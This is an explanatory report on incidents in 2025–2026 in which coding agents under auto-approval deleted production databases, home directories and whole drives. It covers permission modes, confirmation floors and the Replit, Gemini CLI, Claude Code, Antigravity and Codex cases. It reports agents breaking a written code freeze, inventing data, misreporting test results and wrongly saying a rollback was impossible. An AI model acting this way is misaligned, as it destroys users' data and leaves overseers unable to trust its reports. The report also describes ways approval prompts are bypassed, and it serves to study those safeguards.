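# Coding agents that destroyed data or production systems while running without approval prompts, 2025–2026

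## How coding agents come to act without asking, and how to judge whether asking would have helped

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads and edits code and runs commands to complete a task. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent edits files and reruns the tests until they pass. The commands run on a real computer, often with the user's own passwords and access keys, so an agent building a shop's website can also delete the shop's orders. Since July 2025, developers and companies have described a series of incidents in which agents deleted production databases (the live data that real users depend on), emptied home directories and tore down cloud systems. Nobody had attacked these agents, and some had explicit orders to change nothing. They were usually running under auto-approval, a setting or standing rule that lets an agent act without asking the user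 each time. Whether a request for confirmation would have prevented the damage varies from case to case.

### From proposal to command

A language model produces only text, so it acts by writing commands for the harness, the ordinary software around it, to run. The harness checks each command against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or stops to ask the user. When it runs a command, it feeds the result back to the model so that the model can propose the next step.

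Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because its rules are public and detailed. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness lets the agent read files freely but requires the user's approval for most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network connections. Anthropic's sample request contains only a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and four possible answers, two of which reduce the number of later requests: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode with fewer prompts; and no. If the user picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, the harness saves a rule that applies to every future session in the same code repository.

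### Ways to switch off asking

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away, which is why people want fewer prompts. All the main products offer a way to avoid the prompts.

Claude Code skips approval prompts in bypass mode, which users start with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. They accept responsibility once in a dialog, and the harness saves the answer. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside containers or virtual machines, which keep mistakes from reaching the rest of the computer.

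OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes two separate controls in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits which files and networks a command can reach. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before going beyond those limits. Choosing Full Access both removes the sandbox and sets the approval policy to "never".

The code editor Cursor has a mode called Run Everything. Cursor's *Run Modes* also records that the company deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode in May 2026; new users who want that behaviour have to choose the allowlist mode and leave the list empty. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has a "YOLO" mode that runs all tools without asking, which Google's *Core concepts* labels "High risk, high speed." Antigravity, Google's newer agent, asks users to choose a policy on running terminal commands during set-up, as Google's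 *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* shows. A reply in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a July 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, tells a user who still saw prompts to turn them off by selecting full access, setting commands to "Always Proceed", and then adding wildcards to three further lists.

Allow-rules, which exempt certain commands from approval, are a less conspicuous way for agents to come to act without asking. A rule for `npm test` is narrow, but a rule for any command beginning with `python` is much broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files, call a cloud provider or start any other program. The harness checks only the text of the command, not what the program will do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had this `python` rule.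 It also describes a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex run with the checks off.

Hosted products may have no approval prompts to switch off. Cursor's Cloud Agents run on a dedicated machine and never ask for approval. The separate machine protects the user's laptop, but not a remote database if someone has given the agent the password. Lastly, a vendor can replace the user with an automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code now starts most sessions this way.

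Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best available figures on how many people let the agent act without asking. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Of the active command-line users, 49.5% had written a shell allow-rule by hand, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules of the `python` type, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

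The 62% includes both people who once let a test command run without a prompt and people who turned off all prompts. The 25% presumably includes some bypass sessions that ran inside containers, as Anthropic advises. Anthropic also published the figures in an announcement meant to persuade users to let its automated reviewer replace the prompts. The allow-rule figure is the most telling of the three, because nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets almost anything through while still nominally in a mode that requires approval.

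### Four kinds of protection

A confirmation request is one of several safeguards that can keep a proposed command from destroying data, and accounts of the incidents often don't distinguish between these safeguards.

The weakest safeguard is a written instruction, such as "do not touch the production database", given in the conversation or in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. It influences which commands the model proposes, but not which commands the harness will run. In long sessions the harness also compresses earlier conversation to save space, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic warns that its automated reviewer can then stop applying the boundary, because it re-reads the conversation at every check. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which the harness enforces even in bypass mode.

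When the harness enforces a confirmation, the command waits until a person answers, regardless of what remains in the model's context. The safeguard can still fail if the rule doesn't cover the command, the request is unclear, or the person isn't paying attention.

A boundary limits what a command can reach, regardless of who approved it. Examples include sandboxes, access keys that permit reading but not deletion, and development databases that share nothing with production. Boundaries also have gaps, since a sandbox that confines an agent to the project folder still lets it delete that folder.

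Backups are the familiar way to recover after an agent has done damage. Gemini CLI also takes a snapshot of the project's files before the agent modifies them, and the user can return to it with `/restore`. The snapshot covers only project files, so it can't restore a database on another machine.

### The confirmation floor

People who grant a coding agent blanket approval usually want to avoid repeated questions about routine actions such as running tests. Probably few of them also mean to let it erase the disk without asking. A confirmation floor is a short list of actions that the agent must still confirm even with blanket approval. The natural candidates are destructive actions, meaning those that delete or overwrite data, or shut down a running system, in a way that is hard to undo.

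Claude Code requires approval for some commands even in bypass mode. These include `rm` and `rmdir`, which delete files and folders, when the harness recognises the target as a critical path, such as the root of the file system, the home directory or the folder the agent is working in. Users can add "ask" rules, which also apply in bypass mode, to require confirmation for other commands, such as `terraform destroy`, which removes cloud infrastructure. Cursor's File-Deletion Protection can require approval for deletions that the chosen mode would otherwise run automatically.

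Claude Code's built-in check covers only two commands, however, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can miss some uses of those commands and that other commands can delete the same folders. The check does not cover databases or cloud servers unless the user adds them. Since late 2026, users can also remove the critical-path prompt from bypass mode with Anthropic's `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` setting.

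### Three questions for every case

Requiring confirmation would have prevented a particular loss only if a request had appeared, it had shown the real effect of the action, and the person had refused.

Take an invented example. An agent is about to rebuild a website and wants to clear out the old build first, so it proposes:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

In the command `rm -rf $BUILD_DIR/*`, `rm -rf` means "delete, including all subfolders, without asking for confirmation". `$BUILD_DIR` is a variable that stands for a path, and `/*` means everything inside it. If the variable holds `/home/user/shop/build`, the command deletes files that the next build will recreate. But if an earlier script failed and left the variable empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the machine that the user's account has permission to delete.

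Whether the user sees an approval request depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code asks in Manual mode, and by default it also asks in bypass mode, because its critical-path check covers this pattern, a wildcard directly after a variable that might be empty. In Codex with Full Access, or in Gemini CLI's YOLO mode, the command runs without a request. If the agent instead puts the same deletion into a Python script and proposes `python clean.py`, Claude Code's check on `rm` doesn't catch it, and a user with an allow-rule for `python` would see no request even in Manual mode.

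An ordinary approval prompt would show the command as written, not its real effect, along with a description from the agent such as "Clear old build output". The text would be the same whether the variable held the right path or was empty. Claude Code's special prompt for critical paths does better, since it identifies the suspect `rm` and includes instructions for rewriting it. For the Python script, the prompt would show the user a file name.

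Hardly anyone would approve a request to "delete every file you own", but many people would approve one to "clear old build output", especially late in a session. People pay less attention when they must approve many mostly harmless requests, an effect called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped a dangerous command. If a prompt denies the command by default, leaving it unanswered can be safer than having an inattentive person answer it. For example, Claude Code denies the command when nobody answers the critical-path prompt in a bypass-mode terminal session within two minutes.

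In this example, a confirmation might well have saved the disk in one product but could not have done so in another, and even in the first a tired user might have pressed "yes". Other protections would have worked without anyone's attention. If the agent had written `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, the shell would have stopped with an error because the variable was empty. A sandbox would have limited the loss to the folders where it allowed writing. An instruction never to delete anything outside the project would probably not have helped, because according to the agent's own text, it was deleting a build folder inside the project.

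Whether asking would have helped also depends on the cause of the incident. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. In one example of overeager behaviour, an agent told to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase) began deleting the copies on the shared server. That command shows plainly what it does, so a user asked to approve it could catch the problem by reading it. If an agent makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, the command may look correct, and a user with the same misunderstanding will approve it even after reading it carefully.

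### What the evidence can support

Almost everything known about the real cases comes from posts by the people who lost data, statements by vendors, and the agents' own accounts of what they did. The victims usually know best what disappeared and when. They are less reliable on which rules were in force, since many had clicked "don't ask again" weeks before and had no reason to remember it. Vendors can check the logs, but they have products to defend and seldom publish the full record.

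The agent's own account deserves the least weight, and a fact that rests on it alone is uncertain. When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, so a fluent confession is not evidence that the stated reason caused the action. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its automated reviewer because the agent could produce persuasive rationalisations. In tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions when it was also shown those messages and the output of commands. Later experiments have measured how often agents misreport harm they have done.

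Public reports describe damage that occurred without an approval prompt or despite one, but very few describe prompts that prevented damage, because a developer who sees an alarming request and refuses it has no disaster to write about. The reports therefore cannot be used to calculate how often prompts work. Readers can often establish whether a prompt would have appeared, since that depends on documented settings, and sometimes what it would have shown, if the exact command survives. Whether the user would have refused is always an inference. It is strongest where the user had already forbidden the action in writing, but even then it assumes that the user would have recognised the forbidden action in the text of the prompt.

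## July 2025: Replit's agent deletes a production database during a code freeze

The earliest of these incidents happened in July 2025, during a public experiment by the technology investor Jason Lemkin. He runs SaaStr, an online community and events business for founders of subscription software companies. Lemkin set out to build a business app without a developer by describing what he wanted to the coding agent of Replit, a Californian company. People call this "vibe coding", because the user describes the app and mostly leaves the code to the model. Replit's website also hosts the app's code, its database, and the servers that publish it.

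Lemkin posted about the experiment on X almost daily, so the case has an unusually good timeline. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that he did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The evidence consists of his posts, the screenshots he selected, a later article by SaaStr, and statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

### From first prototype to empty database

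On 12 July Lemkin blogged that he had built a prototype in a few hours. He liked that Replit tested the app and pushed it to production "all in one seamless flow", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He began posting daily on X on 13 July, which he counted as Day 4, and was aiming for "a commercial grade app". By 17 July he had been charged $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. He called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

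The agent then began giving inaccurate reports about the app. Lemkin wrote that it "was lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreporting the result of a unit test, a small automatic check that one part of a program works. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates this to 17 July, while The Register puts it a day later. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent reported that almost all of the app's systems were working when they were not. In a video, Lemkin also said the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The agent was running on Anthropic's Claude models, and heise online reports that Lemkin had apparently switched from Opus 4 to the smaller Sonnet 4 because of cost and performance.

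Before the loss, Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze". His standing instructions to the agent, kept in a file called `replit.md`, included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and required the agent to show every proposed change before making it. SaaStr later wrote that he had given eleven warnings in capital letters and that the agent kept changing code anyway. Some of those warnings may have been orders to stop inventing data rather than to observe the freeze, because in The Register's account Lemkin mentions them in the video about the agent's other errors, including the fictional people.

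On 18 July, Day 9 of the experiment, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty. Lemkin posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it since his last session. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had run a database command without permission and destroyed all production data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* cites those replies for the size of the loss, which was records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr's article gives the same figures.

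The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, because Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every earlier version. On 19 July he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback also reverts database changes. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which is enough to explain the false claim without assuming that the agent meant to hide anything. Still, SaaStr says the claim nearly stopped the recovery, and if Lemkin had accepted it, a reversible loss might have become permanent.

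The damage was modest. Lemkin said that the data was real but the app was a demo, and he put his loss at around 100 hours of work. The Stack considered "production" too grand a word for a pet project and the affair a social media storm. That is a fair judgement of the harm, but it matters less when assessing the safeguards, since the agent would have had the same access if the app had been serving paying customers.

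### What the published command could have done

Heise online and 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* transcribe the command in Lemkin's screenshots as `npm run db:push`. npm, a standard tool for JavaScript projects, looks up `db:push` in the project's configuration file and runs the command listed there. Lemkin did not publish that file, but the agent's message mentions Drizzle, a toolkit that connects apps to databases and has a `push` command, so the script was almost certainly a schema push.

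A schema describes a database's structure: which tables exist and which columns each one has. Developers who use Drizzle write the schema in a code file, and a push makes the database match it. According to Drizzle's documentation, the program

1. reads the schema file,
2. reads the structure of the live database,
3. works out the SQL (the language of database commands) that would bring the database into line with the file,
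4. runs that SQL.

The names `db:push` and `push` don't indicate that the command can delete data, and many pushes delete nothing. Drizzle recommends the command for rapid prototyping. Whether a push is harmless depends on how the schema file differs from the database at that moment.

A push can empty a table. Suppose, for example, that an app has a table called `executives` with 1,206 rows, and the agent leaves it out of the schema file while reorganising the code. Because the table is in the database but not in the file, the next push generates `DROP TABLE executives`, which deletes the table and all its rows. The app breaks, so the agent restores the table's definition and pushes again. Drizzle then creates an empty `executives` table with the right columns. Prisma, which makes a rival toolkit, attributes most data loss caused by agents to a few commands that change a database's structure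 in this way.

Drizzle has a safeguard against this. Supermodel Tools' *pgPush()* reproduces the code, which checks whether any of the planned SQL would lose data. If so, it lists the statements, warns in red capitals that the loss cannot be reverted, and asks whether to continue, with "No, abort" as the first option. A `force` setting accepts everything without asking. But when an agent runs the command, the agent can answer yes, and the data's owner may never see the warning. The published messages don't show whether the warning appeared or whether Lemkin's project used `force`.

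The agent's account of the push is also inconsistent with Drizzle's code. In the message 80 Level quotes, the agent said it ran the command "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty", and that it thought the operation was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". In the published code, Drizzle prints that line only when there is no SQL to run, and then does nothing, so a push that ended that way did not delete any rows. Lemkin's project may have used an older version, but a version that printed "No changes detected" and then dropped tables would have had a glaring bug.

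The usual story, that the push in the screenshot did the damage, could still be right if "No changes detected" came from an earlier run or the agent misquoted it. But then something else must explain why the database looked empty before the push. Alternatively, the tables may have already lost their rows, and the agent confessed to the wrong command. This fits the wording better, because Drizzle compares structure and ignores rows, so it would print "No changes detected" for tables that were intact but empty. An earlier push could have emptied them, as in the invented example, or a test could have. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

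There is good evidence that the agent deleted the data. Masad wrote on 20 July that "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database", and Replit could check its logs. He did not name the command. According to NDTV, he also promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit had evidently not finished working that out. The claim that `npm run db:push` deleted the data rests on the agent's word, and Drizzle's own code is evidence against it.

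The agent's own account of the incident is poor evidence. Many headlines repeated its claim that it "panicked", but the agent generated its confession in response to Lemkin's questions, which supplied much of the content. He asked, for example, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", and the agent agreed and listed its offences. When he asked it to rate the severity on a 100-point scale, it answered 95. Other parts of the confession are wrong or doubtful. The agent wrote that it had destroyed all versions of the database, which was false, and that it had "destroyed months of work" on a project that was days old. Learning why an agent would break a freeze requires putting agents back in the same situation and varying the conditions, which researchers did in late 2026.

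### Why the freeze did not hold

Conventional software companies usually enforce a code freeze by setting the code repository to reject new changes. Lemkin's freeze consisted only of written instructions, some in the conversation and some in `replit.md`, and the harness enforced none of them. During the freeze the agent had the same tools and database access as before.

Repeating the order, even eleven times in capitals, could not change that. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze in vibe coding apps like Replit". He added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. Written orders also failed to stop the agent in the PocketOS case of 2026.

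Replit's design made a code freeze especially hard to maintain. SaaStr points out that Replit had no planning-only mode at the time. A user who wanted to discuss the app during a freeze therefore had to do so with an agent that could make edits and run commands in response to any question.

Locking the code would not have been enough either, because a schema push such as `db:push` can change the database without editing any code files. Lemkin had asked for a freeze on both code and actions, and enforcing that would have required the harness to block commands as well as edits.

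The orders mattered so much because Replit then used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app, so the agent's mistakes directly affected live data. Professional teams normally keep a development database with sample records, where a bad push wastes only a few minutes, and a production database that few people can alter. SaaStr admits that it never occurred to the team that preview and development shared a database with the live app. A user who thinks there is a test copy will worry less about commands that are routine on one.

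### Whether a confirmation would have saved the records

No approval request appeared before the agent ran the push in July 2025. According to the agent's own message, Lemkin objected afterward, "You didn't even ask." If Replit had enforced a list of commands that always require confirmation, whether he was asked would have depended on what the list covered. A list limited to obviously destructive commands such as `rm` or `DROP TABLE` would have missed `npm run db:push`, because the harness receives only that command and not the SQL that Drizzle generates from it. The list would have had to include schema pushes or every command that changes the production database.

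When development and production share a database, a rule requiring approval for production changes also covers ordinary development. Someone building an app from scratch may change its tables many times a day, and each change would have prompted the same approval request. Lemkin would probably have approved dozens by Day 9. Separate databases would make the rule much more useful, because requests would be rare and each would concern live data.

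An enforced freeze avoids the problem of the list. If Lemkin had been able to make the harness hold every edit and command until he approved it, the push would have waited. So would a test run, or whatever other command emptied the tables, provided it came after he turned the freeze on. This is a considerable advantage over any list, because it is unclear which command did the damage.

A plain approval prompt would not have shown Lemkin what the command would do to the database. He would have seen `npm run db:push` and a short description by the agent, perhaps "Sync database schema". The agent later wrote that it had thought the operation was safe, so its description might have said that too. The prompt could have been much more informative, because Drizzle works out the changes before it applies them. Its current documentation lists an `explain` option that prints the planned SQL without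 applying it. A harness could run the push with this option first and show the user the result, such as "this will delete the table `executives`" for a destructive push or "No changes detected" for a harmless one.

The case that Lemkin would have refused the command if asked to approve it is stronger than in most incidents. He had forbidden changes in writing, and according to the agent's message, he said "No" and "Stop" as soon as he learned of the push. He had also just spent a day catching the agent in false reports. Most importantly, he did not need to understand the command to refuse it, because any request to change something during a freeze is a sign that the agent is about to break the freeze.

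However, he was building without a developer and relied on the agent for technical facts. He believed what it told him about the rollback, although Replit's guide contradicted it. He told Fortune that with more experience he "would have challenged that". The request would also have come just after the app had lost its data, from an agent that seemed to know what was wrong, proposed a command that sounded like a repair, and reported that it was safe. Plenty of people would approve, and a professional developer might too, since `db:push` is a sensible thing to try when tables seem to be missing.

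He would probably have refused the push during an enforced freeze. Outside a freeze, if the request had shown only the command, he seems at least as likely to have approved it as refused it. But if the tables were already empty when the agent proposed the push, refusing it would have kept the agent within its orders without saving any data. To prevent the loss, he would have had to refuse an earlier command, which nobody has identified.

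### What Replit changed

Replit responded mainly by moving live data out of the agent's reach, giving each app separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that this feature was in beta before the end of July. Heise online adds that Replit planned to extend it to all users automatically within weeks. None of the changes that Masad announced on 20 July made the agent ask for confirmation before running destructive commands, although SaaStr later listed "mandatory human approval for destructive actions" among the defaults it wanted.

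If the development and production databases are separate in a case like Lemkin's, the agent's push or careless test empties only a development copy. This holds whether or not an approval request appears, whatever it shows and however tired the user is. SaaStr judged that the separation would have prevented the deletion entirely, and the mechanism supports that, whichever command was responsible.

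The separation is incomplete. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, but publishing an app applies the development database's structural changes to production, including deleted columns and tables. Replit uses Drizzle's tool for this step. So if the agent removes a table during development and the user then publishes, the table can disappear from production too. Clicking Publish is a kind of confirmation, but as with `db:push`, the consequences depend on a difference between two database structures that a non-programmer may not have looked at.

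Users can also undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on a Replit discussion forum, one user accepts the reasons for keeping two databases but finds the arrangement "a little annoying" during active development and asks how to go back. Another user suggests giving the production app the development database's address and password, which would recreate Lemkin's set-up. Another reply recommends having the agent write a script that pushes development data to production, which would give the agent a new way to overwrite live records.

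In response to the failed code freeze, Replit (2025) announced a planning-only mode, called Plan mode, on 5 September, about seven weeks after the deletion. "We heard the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear", Masad wrote. In Plan mode, the agent reads the project, answers questions and lists tasks, but according to Replit's guide it "won't make any changes to your files". Users can now turn on a setting to prevent changes instead of repeating the instruction in the conversation.

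The planning mode gives people a safe way to talk to the agent, which Lemkin had lacked. When Replit announced the idea, SaaStr doubted that it would "truly enforce code freezes". The doubt is reasonable, because a user who wants one small fix during a freeze has to switch back to building, and the toggle then no longer blocks other changes. A confirmation floor would stay in force while the agent made the fix.

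Masad also promised better recovery. He pointed to a one-click restore of the whole project, and Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation so that it would stop telling users that rollback was impossible. According to Replit's recovery guide, users now have to read a warning and type `restore` before they can restore a scheduled backup of a production database. Replit keeps the data that the backup replaces, but only its support staff can retrieve it. Typing a word takes more attention than clicking yes, and the warning appears when the user is already thinking about the database.

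Right after the deletion, Lemkin wrote "I will never trust Replit again", but a few days later he answered Masad's list of changes with "Mega improvements - love it!" He told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey" but that apps built this way were "not quite there today" for many commercial uses. According to heise online's summary of his advice, nobody can trust these agents by design, so users should be completely sure what data an agent can touch, because it will touch that data.

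Lemkin kept using Replit's agent to build live systems after it deleted his database. According to a Replit customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, he had seven apps in production within three months. The story is marketing, and it can't show whether those apps handle data safely.

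## July 2025 to March 2026: wiped folders, drives and home directories on personal computers

Replit kept earlier versions of Lemkin's database, so he got his records back. An agent on a personal computer can usually delete anything its user can, including photos, documents and unrelated projects, and often there is no backup. Between July 2025 and March 2026, users of four such agents reported that a small cleanup task had emptied a folder, a home directory or a whole drive. Most of these losses seem to have been caused by a problem with a path, the text that specifies which file or folder a command acts on.

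### Gemini CLI: files moved to a folder that did not exist

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Google's Gemini CLI on Windows in July 2025. Slashdot quotes his description of himself as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding". He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into a new folder, "anuraag_xyz project". The agent pointed out that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating the new folder alongside and moving the files across, and then ran:

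`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and `..` stands for the folder one level up. Afterwards Gupta could not find the new folder, and the old one was empty. The agent searched several times and then told him it had lost his data.

According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta concluded that `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, had failed and that the agent had carried on as if it had worked. The Windows command `move` can also rename files, like the Unix command `mv`, which Arch Linux's *MV(1)* describes as "move (rename) files". If `archive` is an existing folder, `move a.txt archive` puts the file inside it. If there is no such folder, the same command renames the file to `archive`. On Gupta's theory, the agent renamed each of his files to `anuraag_xyz project`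 in turn, overwriting the previous one, until only the last remained.

The theory is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and had produced the analysis with the help of AI. Programmers on Hacker News disputed it. One pointed out that `move` with an asterisk stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" instead of overwriting the files one by one. Another noted that the overwriting would have left one file called `anuraag_xyz project`, and that the agent's listing of the desktop showed none. A third believed the command would have created the missing folder. A series of separate one-file moves could have destroyed data as Gupta described, but the command above was a single wildcard move. Nobody in the discussion established where the files went.

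Neither WinBuzzer nor the Hacker News discussion establishes whether Gupta approved the commands one by one. He recovered nothing, though he had been working in a folder set aside for experiments. He filed a bug report on GitHub. WinBuzzer's article includes no reply from Google, so the case remains a user's report.

Mandatory confirmation for deletions would not have triggered a request here, because the agent only created a folder and moved files. If it had asked to move the files, Gupta would have seen his own instruction in Windows syntax and would surely have approved it. Checking that the new folder existed before moving anything into it would have been more useful, as would adding a backslash after the folder's name in the `move` command. In a test that a commenter posted, `move` with that backslash stopped with "The system cannot find the path specified" when the folder was missing,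 and left the file where it was.

### Claude Code: a home directory at the end of a list

On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had wiped a Mac while cleaning up packages in an old code repository. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, gives the command in a blog post on the incident:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are folders inside the repository, and the last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory. Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces `~/` with the full path, such as `/Users/anna/`, so `rm` treats the home directory like the other three folders. On a Mac the home directory holds the desktop, documents and downloads, the settings of most applications, and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of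 the Reddit post, lists all of these among the things the command would remove. The user wrote of "so much work lost" and asked whether the deletion was reversible.

How `~/` got into the list is unknown. The repository may have contained a folder literally named `~`, which a badly written script can create by using `~` where nothing expands it to the path of the home directory. A listing of the repository would then show `~/` next to `tests/` and `plan/`, and an agent that copied those names into a delete command without quotation marks would delete the home directory instead of the stray folder.

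The evidence for this user's report is thin, and, as with other such reports, no vendor has confirmed it. The command comes from Claude's reading of the user's log, and Willison (2025) reproduces that reading but not the log itself. In the Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, posted by tamnd, some readers doubted that the incident had happened. One complained that the user's replies did not address the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, so the permission mode is also unknown.

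If the command is genuine, a confirmation prompt would have had a good chance of stopping it. The home directory lies outside the repository, so a rule requiring confirmation for recursive deletion (deleting a folder with everything in it) outside the project would have applied. The prompt would have shown the real target, but only as two characters after three harmless folder names, where a tired user could easily miss them. A harness can make the target easier to notice by expanding the path first, and few people who had asked for a package clean-up would agree to delete `/Users/anna`.

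One reader in tamnd's thread runs agents in a container that holds only the current project, rather than relying on someone to spot a dangerous command. In the container, `~/` would normally refer to the container's own home directory, which the user can discard.

### Antigravity: from a cache folder to a whole drive

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) dates the loss of a D: drive to 27 November 2025, a few days before the press picked it up. The user, a Greek designer who goes by Tassos M, was building an app with Google's Antigravity. The app's server needed a restart, as Windows Central reports, and for that the agent had to clear the cache, a folder of temporary files that the app can rebuild. The database gives the command that ran:

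`rmdir /s /q d:\`

`rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `d:\` is the top level, or root, of the D: drive. `/q` (quiet) turns off the "Are you sure?" prompt that Windows otherwise shows before removing a folder and its contents. Agents routinely add `/q`, or `-f` with `rm`, because a command that waits for a keystroke would hang. As a result, the operating system's own confirmation is usually already disabled when the harness checks whether the command needs approval.

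Antigravity also showed no approval prompt, because Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run terminal commands without approval. His attempts to recover the data largely failed, but PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that he had most of his work on another drive. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports that he also published a video of his Antigravity console, which makes this case better documented than the Claude Code one. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating. Its developer forum has further reports of this kind, including *CRITICAL BUG*, an unconfirmed account of a wiped C: drive in July 2026.

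When Reddit users told Tassos that Turbo mode had been a risky choice, he replied that if it could lead to such a mistake, "the only option should be OFF". A confirmation floor would be less drastic. Turbo mode could still have run builds and restarted servers without asking, and required approval only to recursively delete something outside the project. The request would have been short, and most Windows users know what `d:\` is, so Tassos would very probably have refused it.

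This assumes that the agent itself wrote `d:\`. Other Windows incidents suggest that an agent can name the correct folder in a command and still delete the drive.

### How a correct-looking path becomes the root of the drive

Windows has two command interpreters, the old `cmd` and the newer PowerShell, and they treat quotation marks differently. Coding agents often work in PowerShell but call `cmd` for its `rmdir` command. Suppose an agent wants to delete the folder `D:\shop\cache` and writes this in PowerShell:

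`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\shop\cache\""`

In many programming languages, `\"` means a quotation mark that belongs to the text and does not end it. PowerShell uses a different character for this, the backtick, and treats the backslash as an ordinary letter. The command then goes wrong in steps:

1. PowerShell ends the quoted text at the second quotation mark, so the first piece is `rmdir /s /q \`.
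2. It passes the rest, including the folder's name, to `cmd` as separate text.
3. `cmd` takes the lone backslash as the first folder to remove. On Windows, a backslash on its own means the root of the current drive.
4. `/s` and `/q` do the rest, without a question.

Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, describes this mistake in a script that was supposed to clear temporary Python folders but emptied a Reddit user's drive. According to the bug report *[Windows] Agent Shell*, Cursor's agent ran a command with the same `\"` pattern to delete one temporary folder, and the deletion spread across the whole D: drive. That report has unusually good evidence, because Windows's own journal of file changes recorded about 210,000 deletions in some 40 seconds. Only files locked by running programs survived.

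*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a report by a Codex user, describes a third command of this form. The agent was trying to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma`. The command timed out after 14 seconds, and almost everything in the project folder was gone. The user guesses that the folder's name was lost between the interpreters, so `rmdir` fell back on the current folder. Under Herter's explanation, the command would have targeted the root of the drive instead. The user mentions no losses outside the project, although the timeout may have stopped the deletion early. OpenAI staff passed the report on for investigation without endorsing either explanation.

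These cases are hard to prevent with a confirmation prompt. A harness that required approval for every recursive deletion would have paused the command, but the user would have seen `rmdir /s /q "qa,comma"`. This looks like a request to delete a test folder that was no longer needed, so the user would have had no reason to refuse. A minimum rule requiring approval only for deletions outside the project might not have triggered a prompt, since the path as written is inside the project.

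The Codex user proposes that the harness work out the full path before deleting anything, and refuse if the result is the root of a drive, the project folder or its parent. That works only if the deletion then uses exactly the path that the harness checked. If another interpreter reads the command again after the check, the mistake can still happen, which is why the user also wants agents to stop passing deletions from PowerShell to `cmd`. PowerShell's own `Remove-Item -LiteralPath` takes the folder's name as it stands. (Linked folders, which figure in incidents from later in 2026, can defeat even this check.)

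### Codex on Windows: hundreds of gigabytes

In early March 2026, users of OpenAI's new Codex app for Windows began to report much larger losses. The first post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes the deletion of more than 370 GB: user files, installed programs, games and other projects. The author had been using the GPT-5.4 model in Full Access mode. Other users soon added their own cases:

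- One had asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project, and lost 700 GB. The user noticed only when errors appeared for system files that Codex lacked permission to delete.
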